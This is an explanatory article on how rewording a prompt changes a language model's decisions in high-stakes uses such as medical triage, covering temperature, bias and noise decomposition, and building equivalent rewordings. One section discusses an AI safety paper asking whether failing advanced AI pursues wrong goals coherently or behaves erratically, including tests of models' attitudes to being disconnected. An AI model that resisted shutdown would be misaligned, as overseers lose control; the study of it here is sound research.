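# How much a language model's decisions change when the prompt is reworded, and what that means for high-stakes use

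## The problem: the same case, worded differently, can get a different decision

A large language model is a computer program that reads a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply. When used as an adviser, it reads a description of someone's situation and returns a decision, such as how urgent a set of symptoms is. The reply depends on the exact text of the prompt, so two descriptions with the same meaning can lead to different decisions. Researchers usually call this prompt sensitivity. A *case* is the underlying situation, such as one patient with fixed facts. An *equivalent rewording* puts the same case or instruction in other words and should leave the right decision unchanged. *Wording variance* is the variation in a model's output caused by switching between equivalent rewordings.

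Take an invented patient, Dana, who could send any of these messages to an AI health assistant:

1. "I'm a 46-year-old woman. My left calf has been swollen and painful for two days. Four days ago I was on a ten-hour flight. I'm not short of breath and I have no chest pain. What should I do?"
2. "Hi, my left calf's been painful and swollen for two days. I'm a woman, 46, and I was on a ten-hour flight four days ago. No chest pain, and I'm not breathless. What should I do?"
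3. "Four days ago I was on a ten-hour flight, and for two days I've had a swollen, painful left calf. I have no chest pain and I'm not short of breath. I'm 46 and a woman. What should I do?"

The assistant has to place Dana on a five-level scale: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used that scale in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Suppose the doctors who review Dana's case agree that she needs urgent primary care because she may have a blood clot in her leg. Suppose the assistant also recommends urgent primary care in response to messages 1 and 3, but a routine GP appointment in response to message 2. Her leg is the same in all three messages, but if she sends message 2,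 the assistant's advice would delay her care.

The trial's transcripts contain a similar real pair. Two participants, both playing a patient with bleeding around the brain, told OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. But the wording may not explain the difference, because only one of them said the headache had come on suddenly, and a doctor could reasonably act on that detail. To attribute a difference to the wording, a tester needs messages that state the same facts, as Dana's do.

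### From prompt to probabilities

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. The model uses those numbers to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the usual way of picking as a weighted random choice, so a token with probability 0.7 is picked about seven times in ten.

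That random pick is why Dana could send message 1 twice and get two different answers. This variation between answers to an identical prompt is called *sampling variance*. The model calculates each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already picked, so one unlikely pick early in a reply can change everything after it.

A prompt's wording affects the model's probabilities before any random sampling, because the model calculates them directly from the tokens. It has no separate step that reduces the message to a list of clinical facts and decides from that list. Training pushes a model towards similar probabilities for messages with similar meanings, but nothing in the calculation forces those probabilities to be equal. "Not breathless" and "not short of breath" are represented by different numbers, so the resulting probabilities can differ somewhat.

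### What temperature does

Testers often try to get rid of variation by turning down the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the pick. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the formula. If token *i* has score *y<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

where *N* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores, so the leading token takes a larger share. At zero the formula would divide by zero, and the software simply takes the token with the highest score every time. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

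For a made-up example, suppose Dana's case has only two possible triage levels, each a single token. After message 1, urgent primary care scores 2.0 and the routine appointment scores 1.0. After message 2, urgent primary care scores 1.0 and the routine appointment scores 1.4.

| Temperature | Message 1: urgent / routine | Message 2: urgent / routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 40% / 60% |
| 0.5 | 88% / 12% | 31% / 69% |
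| 0 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

At temperature 1, both messages produce a mixture of answers. At temperature 0, each message produces the same answer every time, but the two messages get different answers. A tester who ran message 1 a hundred times at temperature 0 would see no variation and might call the assistant consistent. But the wording changed the scores, which the temperature setting doesn't affect.

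If urgent care had stayed even slightly ahead after message 2, temperature zero would have returned the same level for both messages and hidden the shift. A small effect from the wording can change the decision only if the lead is narrow. Consistent with this, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProSA* that the models they tested were less sensitive to the prompt when they gave their output a higher probability.

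Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove even the sampling variance. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. A server handles many users' requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. He sent one short request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When he replaced the calculation routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Those versions ran more slowly, and someone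 who rents a model over the internet usually cannot install them.

Testers cannot set the temperature to zero on several current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports temperature. With such models, testers can only learn how much of the variation comes from sampling by sending the identical prompt repeatedly and counting how often the decision changes.

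In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared how often a model's answers disagree when a question is reworded with how often they disagree when the same wording is repeated. They gave four models about 400 factual and mathematical questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, with five runs per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers disagreed (one right, one wrong) more often when the wordings differed than when they were the same. For the small model Qwen-3 8B, on questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so two of its answers could rarely disagree.

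The 17.2% includes sampling variance, because each answer to a new wording is also a new sample. Under greedy decoding, which gives a cleaner comparison, answers differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases across repeated runs of one wording, and in up to 16.4% across different wordings. This is good evidence that rewording changes answers more than sampling variance alone would. However, none of the four models was near the frontier in 2026, and the test used quiz questions with known answers, so the result does not show how large either effect is for a current model doing triage.

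### What else can change the answer

A tester who sees Dana's triage level change has more suspects than wording and chance, and only some of them count as equivalent rewordings.

| Source of variation | Example with Dana | Equivalent rewording? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "not breathless" for "not short of breath" | Yes, if every fact survives |
| Order of information | The flight comes first instead of last | Yes, if the timeline stays the same |
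| Answer format | The model must reply with one letter instead of a paragraph | No, the required reply is different |
| Repeated runs | Message 1 again, unaltered | No, the prompt is identical |
| Choice of model | Another company's assistant | No |
| Model updates | The same assistant after a new release | No |

The first row is harder than it looks, because a small change in wording can change the facts. Replacing "calf" with "lower leg" loses a fact, since the shin is also part of the lower leg. In medicine, the dangerous slips involve negation, timing and severity. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic similarity scores can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close matches. If a slip like that gets into the test set, the model is right to change its answer, but the tester will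 record a fault. Missing facts cause the same confusion in real use. When Bean and colleagues read 30 of their conversations closely, 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the relevant information. A different answer to an incomplete message is not wording variance, though it is a serious problem for patients.

Order is a little more complicated than the table suggests. Moving Dana's age to the end leaves the facts the same, but "my calf swelled up and then I flew" describes a different history. Layout (line breaks, capitals and the punctuation between a label and its text) counts as wording because changing it alters neither the facts nor the required reply. Answer format needs its own column in the results. Asking for a single letter can change what the model produces, and it also changes how the tester reads the reply, so a difference may come from the scoring.

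Any test of a model goes out of date when the model is replaced. OpenAI's developer reference gave one GPT-5.2 model a shutdown date of 10 August 2026, and GPT-5.1 has a shutdown date of 1 April 2027. A hospital that tested either model will have to test its replacement too, even if the overall scores are similar, because a similar score can hide changes on individual questions. Faghih and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off and on. Average accuracy on a set of exam questions fell by only 3 points, but 25% of the questions became easier to get right across wordings and 32% became harder.

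### The first warnings, 2023 and 2024

Prompt sensitivity first drew wide attention as a problem for benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts on 53 tasks. With ten randomly chosen layouts per task, the median gap between best and worst was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest gap, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. They wanted developers to report a range of scores over plausible layouts. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions across 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger model in the same family by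 46%. On one task, a model ranked first under one phrasing and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues recommended testing on many paraphrases and choosing a summary figure that suits the intended use. Zhuo and colleagues tested twelve versions of each prompt with greedy decoding, so random sampling could not explain the differences. They warned that the average score can stay steady while answers to individual questions change. The models in these studies are long out of date, and later sections give current results.

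### One person, one wording, one answer

The warning about averages matters most when the decision is high-stakes, here meaning that a mistake can do serious harm and the person affected usually gets one answer, from one wording. Dana sends one message and does not see the answers the other two wordings would have produced. She has no particular reason to suspect that those answers would have been different.

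Two assistants can have the same average accuracy but fail in different ways. Suppose each is tested on 100 patients, with ten wordings per patient, and is right 80% of the time. The first is right about 80 of the patients and wrong about the other 20, whatever the wording. The second is right about every patient under eight of the ten wordings. With the first, a careful tester can find the 20 patients and perhaps see what they have in common, and a hospital can send people like them straight to a nurse. With the second, there is no such group because every patient runs a one-in-five risk that depends on phrasing, and two people with the same swollen calf can leave with different advice. Judgment research calls the first kind of failure *bias*, an average error that persists however many judgments are pooled, and the second *noise*, unwanted scatter between judgments of the same case.

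Real models differ in this way too. Faghih and colleagues compared four models whose accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by at most 2.8 points. The share of problems that each model got right under every wording differed by as much as 11.1 points. On the exam questions, the typical model answered 37% of items correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. For about 11% of items, the benchmark's official wording was misleading because the model answered correctly under that wording and incorrectly under most of the others, or the reverse.

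It also matters whether the user can tell that an answer is wrong. A programmer whose code fails to run can rephrase the request and try again, so one success in five attempts may be enough. Dana would find out that "routine appointment" was wrong only when her leg got worse or she could not breathe. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average success and found that about half the pairs switched order depending on whether a model had to succeed on one of five wordings or on all five. The ranking that requires success on all five is the relevant one for Dana.

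## Splitting error into bias and noise

Two assistants that are each right 80% of the time can owe their mistakes to very different mixtures of bias and noise, so a tester needs a way to divide the error. The usual way comes from research on human judgment. In their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein looked at organisations where many people make the same kind of decision, such as courts, insurers and hospitals. They called anyone who makes such a decision a judge, in or out of a courtroom. Their framework comes down to three equations:

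$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

System noise is the noise across all of an organisation's judges. The equations use squares because variances, unlike standard deviations, add up. For example, noise of 3 points from one source and 4 points from another, unrelated source combines to 5 points, not 7.

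### The error equation

Suppose *n* judges score the same case, and the reference answer (the answer treated as correct) is *t*. Judge *i* gives the score *x<sub>i</sub>* and so makes the error *e<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *t*. Call the average error *b*. Each judge's error is then *b* plus that judge's own distance from the average, *d<sub>i</sub>*. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives

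$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (b+d_i)^2 = b^2 + 2b\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2$$

Differences from an average always sum to zero, so the middle term disappears. The first term is bias² and the last is noise². With a reference of 40 and scores of 48 and 52, the errors are 8 and 12, and the mean squared error is (64 + 144) / 2 = 104. This is the sum of bias² (10² = 100) and noise² (2² = 4).

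The result holds for any list of numbers, whether or not they follow a bell curve or come from independent judges. Kahneman told Evan Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that it was "completely trivial", but he thought it extremely important because people already accept that bias is a big problem and the equation gives noise equal weight.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

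The other two equations divide the noise by source. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) gives examples from radiation oncology, where doctors outline a tumour on a scan before treating it. If one oncologist consistently draws larger outlines than her colleagues, that is level noise. If she differs from them only on certain kinds of tumour, that is pattern noise. If she would outline the same tumour differently at the end of a long shift, that is occasion noise.

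Occasion noise is counted as part of pattern noise for a practical reason. If each oncologist outlines each tumour only once, a passing lapse on one scan looks the same as a lasting quirk about that kind of tumour. Telling them apart requires the oncologist to outline the same scan again, and the part of the error that repeats is stable pattern noise. In the book's tentative ranking, pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, and most of it is stable.

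### The noise audit

To measure noise, Kahneman and his co-authors recommend a noise audit. An organisation writes a set of realistic cases and gives them all to several people who do the same job. Each person works alone and answers a precise question, such as what premium to charge. The auditor then looks at how much the answers to each case differ. In one example from the book, which Nesterak raised with Kahneman, an insurer's executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was about 55%.

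An auditor can measure noise without knowing the right premium, *t*. A judge's error minus the average error is (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *t*) − (the average score − *t*). The two *t*'s cancel, leaving the difference between the judge's score and the average score. The auditor can therefore measure noise on cases where experts disagree or the outcome is still unknown. Measuring bias and mean squared error does require *t*. An assistant that recommends self-care to everyone has no noise, so low noise is not evidence of accuracy.

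The auditor must measure the spread within each case, because different cases ought to get different answers. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, imagine annotators who all agree that 60 sentences are plausible (1) and 40 are implausible (0). If pattern noise is defined as the standard deviation across the sentences' average labels, it comes to 0.49, even though the annotators never disagree. Kejriwal and colleagues propose calculating the standard deviation of each sentence's labels instead, then measuring the spread of those values. This gives zero under perfect agreement, but also when annotators split evenly on every sentence, so it isn't a safe measure either.

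Their audit also found that noise among human labellers changed estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent. Reference answers written by people therefore contain noise too, and a mistaken one distorts the bias and the mean squared error but not the measured noise.

### Wordings as judges

The framework applies to a language model if each wording counts as a judge and each repeated run as an occasion. Alternatively, each model can count as a judge.

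| In the book | One model, several wordings | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A wording | A model |
| Occasion | Another run of the identical prompt | Another run of the identical prompt |
| Level noise | One wording draws higher scores on all cases | One model gives higher scores on all cases |
| Stable pattern noise | A wording raises the scores of some cases and lowers others | A model is severe about some cases and lenient about others |

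Whether to treat wordings or models as judges depends on who is asking. A hospital that has bought one assistant wants to know how much its patients' phrasing matters, so it should treat wordings as judges. A health ministry whose citizens use a dozen different assistants may care more about differences between models. But if the ministry sends every model the same wording, it can't measure wording variance. If it changes the wording from run to run, wording variance gets counted as occasion noise and is easy to mistake for chance. Larger designs treat models, wordings and runs as separate sources of variance.

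Treating wordings as judges also requires applying each wording to every case. This is easy with instructions, since a tester can pair three versions of "rate how urgent this is" with each patient's description. It's harder with the descriptions themselves. Dana's second message has no counterpart among other patients' messages unless the tester rewrites them all by the same rule, such as putting the timeline first. With freely written paraphrases, a tester can measure the total wording variance but can't divide it into level noise and stable pattern noise.

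### A worked example

Suppose a model rates how urgent two cases are on a scale from 0 to 100. Each case appears in three wordings, and the tester runs each prompt twice.

| | Reference answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 40 | 48, 52 | 38, 42 | 58, 62 | 50 |
| Case B | 20 | 28, 32 | 28, 32 | 28, 32 | 30 |

**Bias.** The average score is 10 points too high in both case A and case B, so the bias is 10 and bias² is 100.

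**Level noise.** The average error over both cases is 10 under wording 1, 5 under wording 2 and 15 under wording 3. These differ from the overall average of 10 by 0, −5 and +5, so level noise² is (0 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 16.67.

**Stable pattern noise.** If wording 2 lowered every score by 5, case A would average 45 under it and case B would average 25. The actual averages are 40 and 30, which differ from those by −5 and +5. If wording 3 raised every score by 5, the averages would be 55 and 35. The actual averages are 60 and 30, which differ by +5 and −5. Under wording 1, neither case differs from its expected average. Four of the six combinations of case and wording are off by 5, so stable pattern noise² is (4 × 25) / 6 = 16.67.

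**Occasion noise.** Every score lies 2 points from the average of its pair, so occasion noise² is 4.

Pattern noise² is then 16.67 + 4 = 20.67, and system noise² is 16.67 + 20.67 = 37.33 after rounding. Adding bias² gives a mean squared error of 137.33. Averaging the twelve squared errors directly gives the same result, 1,648 / 12 = 137.33.

Rewording never changes the average score in case B, so all of the wording variance comes from case A, where it is 66.67. Averaging this with case B's zero gives 33.33, which the method divides equally between level noise and stable pattern noise. A tester who reports only the components would hide that all the risk from rewording falls on one patient.

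The example is tidy in another respect, because the average error is the same in both cases. When it differs, the sum needs one more term, the variance of the average errors between cases:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of average error between cases} + \text{system noise}^2$$

Suppose case B's reference answer were 40 instead of 20. The model would be 10 points too high on case A and 10 points too low on case B. The overall bias would be zero because these errors cancel, but the new term would be 100. The mean squared error would still be 137.33, so anyone who took zero bias to mean that the model was accurate would be badly misled.

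In real data, this term also includes error that no judge could avoid. For example, if the reference answer is what a scan later shows, the patient's message may not contain enough information to predict it. Psychologists studied this problem long before 2021. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* describes their "lens model", which separates error due to imperfect clues from error due to people using the clues inconsistently.

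The table also shows why nobody should estimate bias from one wording. A tester who used only wording 3 would report a bias of 15, while one who used only wording 2 would report 5. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) tests whether an apparent bias in models that stand in for customers in market research belongs to the model or disappears when the question is reworded. In one test, a cue meant to make a cheaper flight more attractive lowered the probability of choosing it in nearly every version, for both Gemma models tested. An effect this consistent across wordings is good evidence of a bias in the model.

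### When the decision is a category

Triage levels are categories, so there is no obvious way to subtract one from another. One solution is to work with probabilities. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) sets out several versions of the split between bias and noise for categories.

The Brier score measures squared error by writing the reference answer as a list, with 1 for the right category and 0 for the others, and summing the squared gaps between that list and the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the model gave urgent care a probability of 73% after Dana's message 1 and 40% after message 2. If urgent care is right and there are only two options, the squared errors are 2 × 0.27² = 0.15 and 2 × 0.60² = 0.72, which average 0.43. The average prediction for urgent care is 56.5%. The squared error of that prediction, 0.38, is the bias² part, and the remaining 0.05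 is variance.

Log-loss measures error as minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so confident mistakes produce large errors. It also splits into bias and variance, provided that the "average prediction" is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dana's log-loss of 0.62 splits into 0.56 of bias and 0.06 of variance. Variance makes up about 13% of her error by the Brier score and about 10% by log-loss, so a tester has to say which measure a percentage refers to. Log-loss is infinite if the model gives the right answer a probability of zero, so Hägele and colleagues add a tiny constant to every probability.

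Many systems return a decision without probabilities. A tester can still use the Brier version by giving the chosen category 1 and the others 0, but people usually want to know how often the decision is wrong. For that error rate, bias is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and variance is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. Variance raises the error rate when the most common answer is right, because every other answer is then a mistake, but it can lower the error rate when the most common answer is wrong, because some of the other answers may be right.

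Suppose a patient needs urgent care, and a model recommends a routine appointment under 90% of wordings and urgent care under the other 10%. An update makes the model less consistent, and it now recommends urgent care under 30% of wordings. Its accuracy on this patient has tripled because its answers vary more. With five triage levels, the gain would be smaller, since some of the changed answers would be wrong too.

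The same change looks different in the Brier version, where the error falls from 1.8 to 1.4, with bias² falling from 1.62 to 0.98 and variance rising from 0.18 to 0.42. Variance always adds to the error here, so the improvement comes from lower bias. Hägele and colleagues report bias and variance for the simple error rate but don't calculate variance's share of it, because variance is added on some questions and subtracted on others.

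### The Hot Mess of AI

Their paper is the best-known attempt to apply the split to language models. Hägele and colleagues did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and their question was about AI safety: when advanced AI fails, will it consistently pursue a wrong goal, or will it behave erratically, like a "hot mess"? They defined error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance:

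$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Here *i* indexes the questions in a test. A value of 0 means the model repeats the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all the error is scatter. The formula measures bias separately for each question, so the bias includes the differences between cases that needed an extra term above.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all more than a year old by December 2026. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how a model responds to the prospect of being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by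 step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every setting. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. Model size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. In the small trained models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. For o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from *E* answers cut the variance to about 1/*E* of its original value and did not change the bias. This held for groups of up to 32 answers, the largest tested.

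On the software repairs and the safety questions, the 30 answers came from rerunning the same prompt, so their variance is occasion noise. On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues placed ten different sets of worked examples before the question and ran each set three times. This changed the prompt but not the wording of the question. The main results pool the variance from changing the examples with the variance from rerunning the same prompt. *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore provides no estimate of wording variance, though its method would produce one if ten rewordings of the question replaced the ten sets of examples.

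In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM sharply criticized the paper's measure of coherence. He objected that it would rate a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, and a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. He also argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, contrary to the paper's emphasis. One of the researchers replied that the measure concerns what errors are made of, not how many there are. He called the result on reasoning length extremely robust and the relationship with size complex. Hägele and colleagues accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated the implications. In their revised summary, they describe the relationship with model intelligence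 as inconsistent.

RobertM's first point matters for anyone who uses the measure. In the earlier example of the patient who needs urgent care, variance makes up 10% of the Brier error before the update and 30% after it, the same percentages as the model's accuracy. The variance share always equals accuracy when the model simply picks one of two options on a single question. A higher share can therefore go with a better model, so the total error should always be reported alongside the share.

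A second post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, disputes what the result on reasoning length means. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one because of how the questions are built. Splitting the answers within each question doesn't rule this out. The correlation holds, but the experiments don't show that longer reasoning itself makes a model erratic.

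### How far wordings resemble judges

An auditor can use an insurer's payroll to test every underwriter, or a random sample, and their average decision then describes what a random customer can expect. Nobody has a comparable list of all the ways a prompt could describe a swollen calf, so the tester chooses which wordings to include and how much weight to give each.

The worked example gave each wording a third of the weight. Suppose instead that 80% of patients write in the style of wording 2, and 10% in each of the other two. The same twelve scores now give these results:

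| | Equal weights | 10%, 80%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 100 | 42.25 |
| Variance of average error between cases | 0 | 12.25 |
| Level noise² | 16.67 | 10.25 |
| Stable pattern noise² | 16.67 | 10.25 |
| Occasion noise² | 4 | 4 |
| Mean squared error | 137.33 | 79 |

The mean squared error falls by more than 40% even though the model hasn't changed. Equal weights are a reasonable default for a stress test, but a claim about what patients will experience needs weights based on how patients actually write.

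A second difference is that people don't draw a new wording at random each time. Suppose one group of patients always writes in the style of wording 3. Their scores are 20 points too high in case A and 10 points too high in case B, so their average error is 15 and their bias² is 225. Rewording adds no noise for them, because they never use another wording. An audit of all patients would record their error as noise, but for them it is bias. The book makes a similar distinction for people. As Wahid and colleagues explain it, a psychological bias adds to statistical bias if most judges share it, and to noise if it differs from judge to judge.

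Small changes in style can alter a model's decision. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), researchers had language models choose between two options, or neither, and then added features such as social-media fillers or discourse particles from several varieties of English to the prompts. With random sampling off, each of those two changes altered about 12% of a Llama model's decisions. For a GPT model, each type of change on its own altered only about 2%. These changes would amount to bias if a group's way of writing pushed decisions about its members mostly in the same direction, but they could also cancel out. Clinical studies have looked for such a pattern.

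A model's answers to different wordings are also less independent than the judgments of colleagues. Underwriters trained at different firms may correct one another's mistakes, but when one model is given three wordings, an error from its training can affect all three answers. Agreement between the answers shows that phrasing matters little for that case, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

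The framework suits models better than people in one way, because occasion noise is easier to measure in models. An oncologist who sees the same scan twice may remember it and repeat her first answer, but a model that starts a fresh session with no stored history has no memory of the earlier run.

### Objections to the framework

The book defines noise as *unwanted* variability. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, objects that this definition takes for granted the hard question of why, if some judges are lenient and others average, the lenient ones count as noisy. Kahneman replied to Nesterak that the concept is meant for organisations that want to speak with one voice, and that nobody should want identical film reviewers. The objection is weaker for equivalent rewordings, because they give no good reason for the triage level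 to differ.

The writer Michael Blastland raised a different problem in Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021). The book acknowledges that its error equation doesn't apply to evaluative judgments, such as how severe a sentence should be, because they have no true value to measure error against. Blastland thought this undermined some of the book's main examples. He is right about the error equation, and a tester without a defensible reference answer shouldn't report a bias or a mean squared error. The noise equations still apply because the reference answer cancels out of them, and two defendants with identical cases can still object to different sentences. But without a true value, less noise means more equal treatment, not necessarily more accurate decisions.

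Other critics doubt that reducing noise is safe. The Michigan notice argues that the book wrongly treats AI as noiseless, and that a model trained on noisy human decisions may turn their variation into a consistent bias. It argues that this contradicts the claim that bias and noise contribute to error independently. The equation still holds, because it only adds up the errors in a given set of judgments, but a change meant to reduce noise can also change the bias. For instance, if a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, setting its temperature to zero can make it give that answer every time.

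Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated how bias and noise interact. Four simulated officers met some of 1,000 residents at random and decided whom to detain, with advice from either a perfectly consistent algorithm or a noisy human colleague. Noise softened the effect of strongly biased advice. Noisier advice did not make the number of detentions vary more between simulations, and Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied concluded that noise in a population can't simply be traced back to individual sources, which they see as a challenge to noise audits. The first finding is a fair warning about biased advice. The second is weaker as an objection to audits, because they measured variation in totals, where individual errors can cancel out. An audit measures disagreement about the same person, which matters because someone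 wrongly detained is not helped by an opposite error in another case.

Blastland's remaining objection, which applies directly to triage, is that squared error treats 10 points too high and 10 points too low as equally bad, even when one does far more harm. If a company overestimates how much weight a lift can carry, people can die, whereas underestimating it only wastes money. If a model's average answer is on the dangerous side, making it more consistent can increase the harm, as with the patient who received urgent care only when the model departed from its usual answer. The book's answer is to first make the estimate as accurate and consistent as possible, then let the people in charge apply their own tolerance for risk. For Dana, that could mean asking the model how likely a clot is and having clinicians set the probability at which a patient goes to urgent care. They could set it low,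 because an unnecessary examination does much less harm than a missed clot.

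## Building a set of rewordings that mean the same

Measuring noise across wordings only works if they all keep the facts of the case. A tester therefore has to start by building a set of rewordings and showing that they are equivalent. The work has five steps:

1. Write down every fact that must stay the same.
2. Choose the kinds of rewording that the system's users produce.
3. Generate candidates of each kind.
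4. Check each candidate against the original.
5. Record every rejected candidate and the reason.

The tester should finish all five before looking at any of the model's answers. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to search harder for faults in the rewordings that changed the decision.

### Fixing the facts

When Alkaeed and colleagues had a model reword medical questions, they told it not to change numbers, units, negation, timing, side of the body, severity, medications or doses. It also wasn't allowed to add facts, remove facts or introduce uncertainty. For Dana's message 1, a similar list gives this fact sheet:

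| Kind of fact | What message 1 contains |
|---|---|
| Person | A woman, aged 46 |
| Symptoms and place | Swelling and pain in the left calf |
| Timing | Symptoms for two days; a ten-hour flight four days ago |
| Severity | No degree given |
| Negation | Not short of breath; no chest pain |
| Medication | None mentioned |
| Request | "What should I do?" |

The empty rows on the sheet matter too, because they mark details that a rewording shouldn't add. Calling the pain "slight" adds a severity that Dana never gave, and mentioning the contraceptive pill adds a risk factor for clots. The request also belongs on the sheet, because asking "Do I need to go to hospital?" invites a yes or no, which changes the answer format.

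### Choosing and generating rewordings

Alkaeed and colleagues used ten kinds of rewording: expanding abbreviations, adding abbreviations, changing clinical language to lay language, the reverse, reordering sentences, switching from active to passive voice, reframing the question, changing the documentation style, changing the format, and trimming redundant words. These suit the material: 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and 100 from DiagnosisQA.

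Patients word their questions differently from exam writers. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,697 requests for a diagnosis from an online consultation service, and 99.6% were in the first person. It also labelled features such as a guess at the diagnosis, irrelevant details, several requests in one message, and an emotional or urgent tone. Testers of a health assistant for the public can learn more from messages like these than from exam questions. But a guess at the diagnosis adds content, so its effect needs to be tested separately from the effect of rewording.

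For each question, Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write one candidate rewording of each kind. If it couldn't make a change safely, it was supposed to leave the question unchanged and say so. An unchanged copy would pass any equivalence check and make the tested model look stable, so their software requested a new version, up to three times, if a candidate was identical to the original or too close to another candidate.

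### Why similarity scores miss reversals

A common way to check meaning is to compare embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists, *u* and *v*, point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and the tester accepts any pair above some threshold. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that the score mostly reflects the topic. "Has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" have the same topic, so they can score high despite their opposite meanings. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) adds that the usual training goals for these models don't specify how much a mismatch in side, severity or measurement should matter clinically.

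Embedding models can give high similarity scores to sentences with opposite meanings. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 from three embedding models for "evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changed "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research funding, and the two versions scored 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless edit also accepts the negation.

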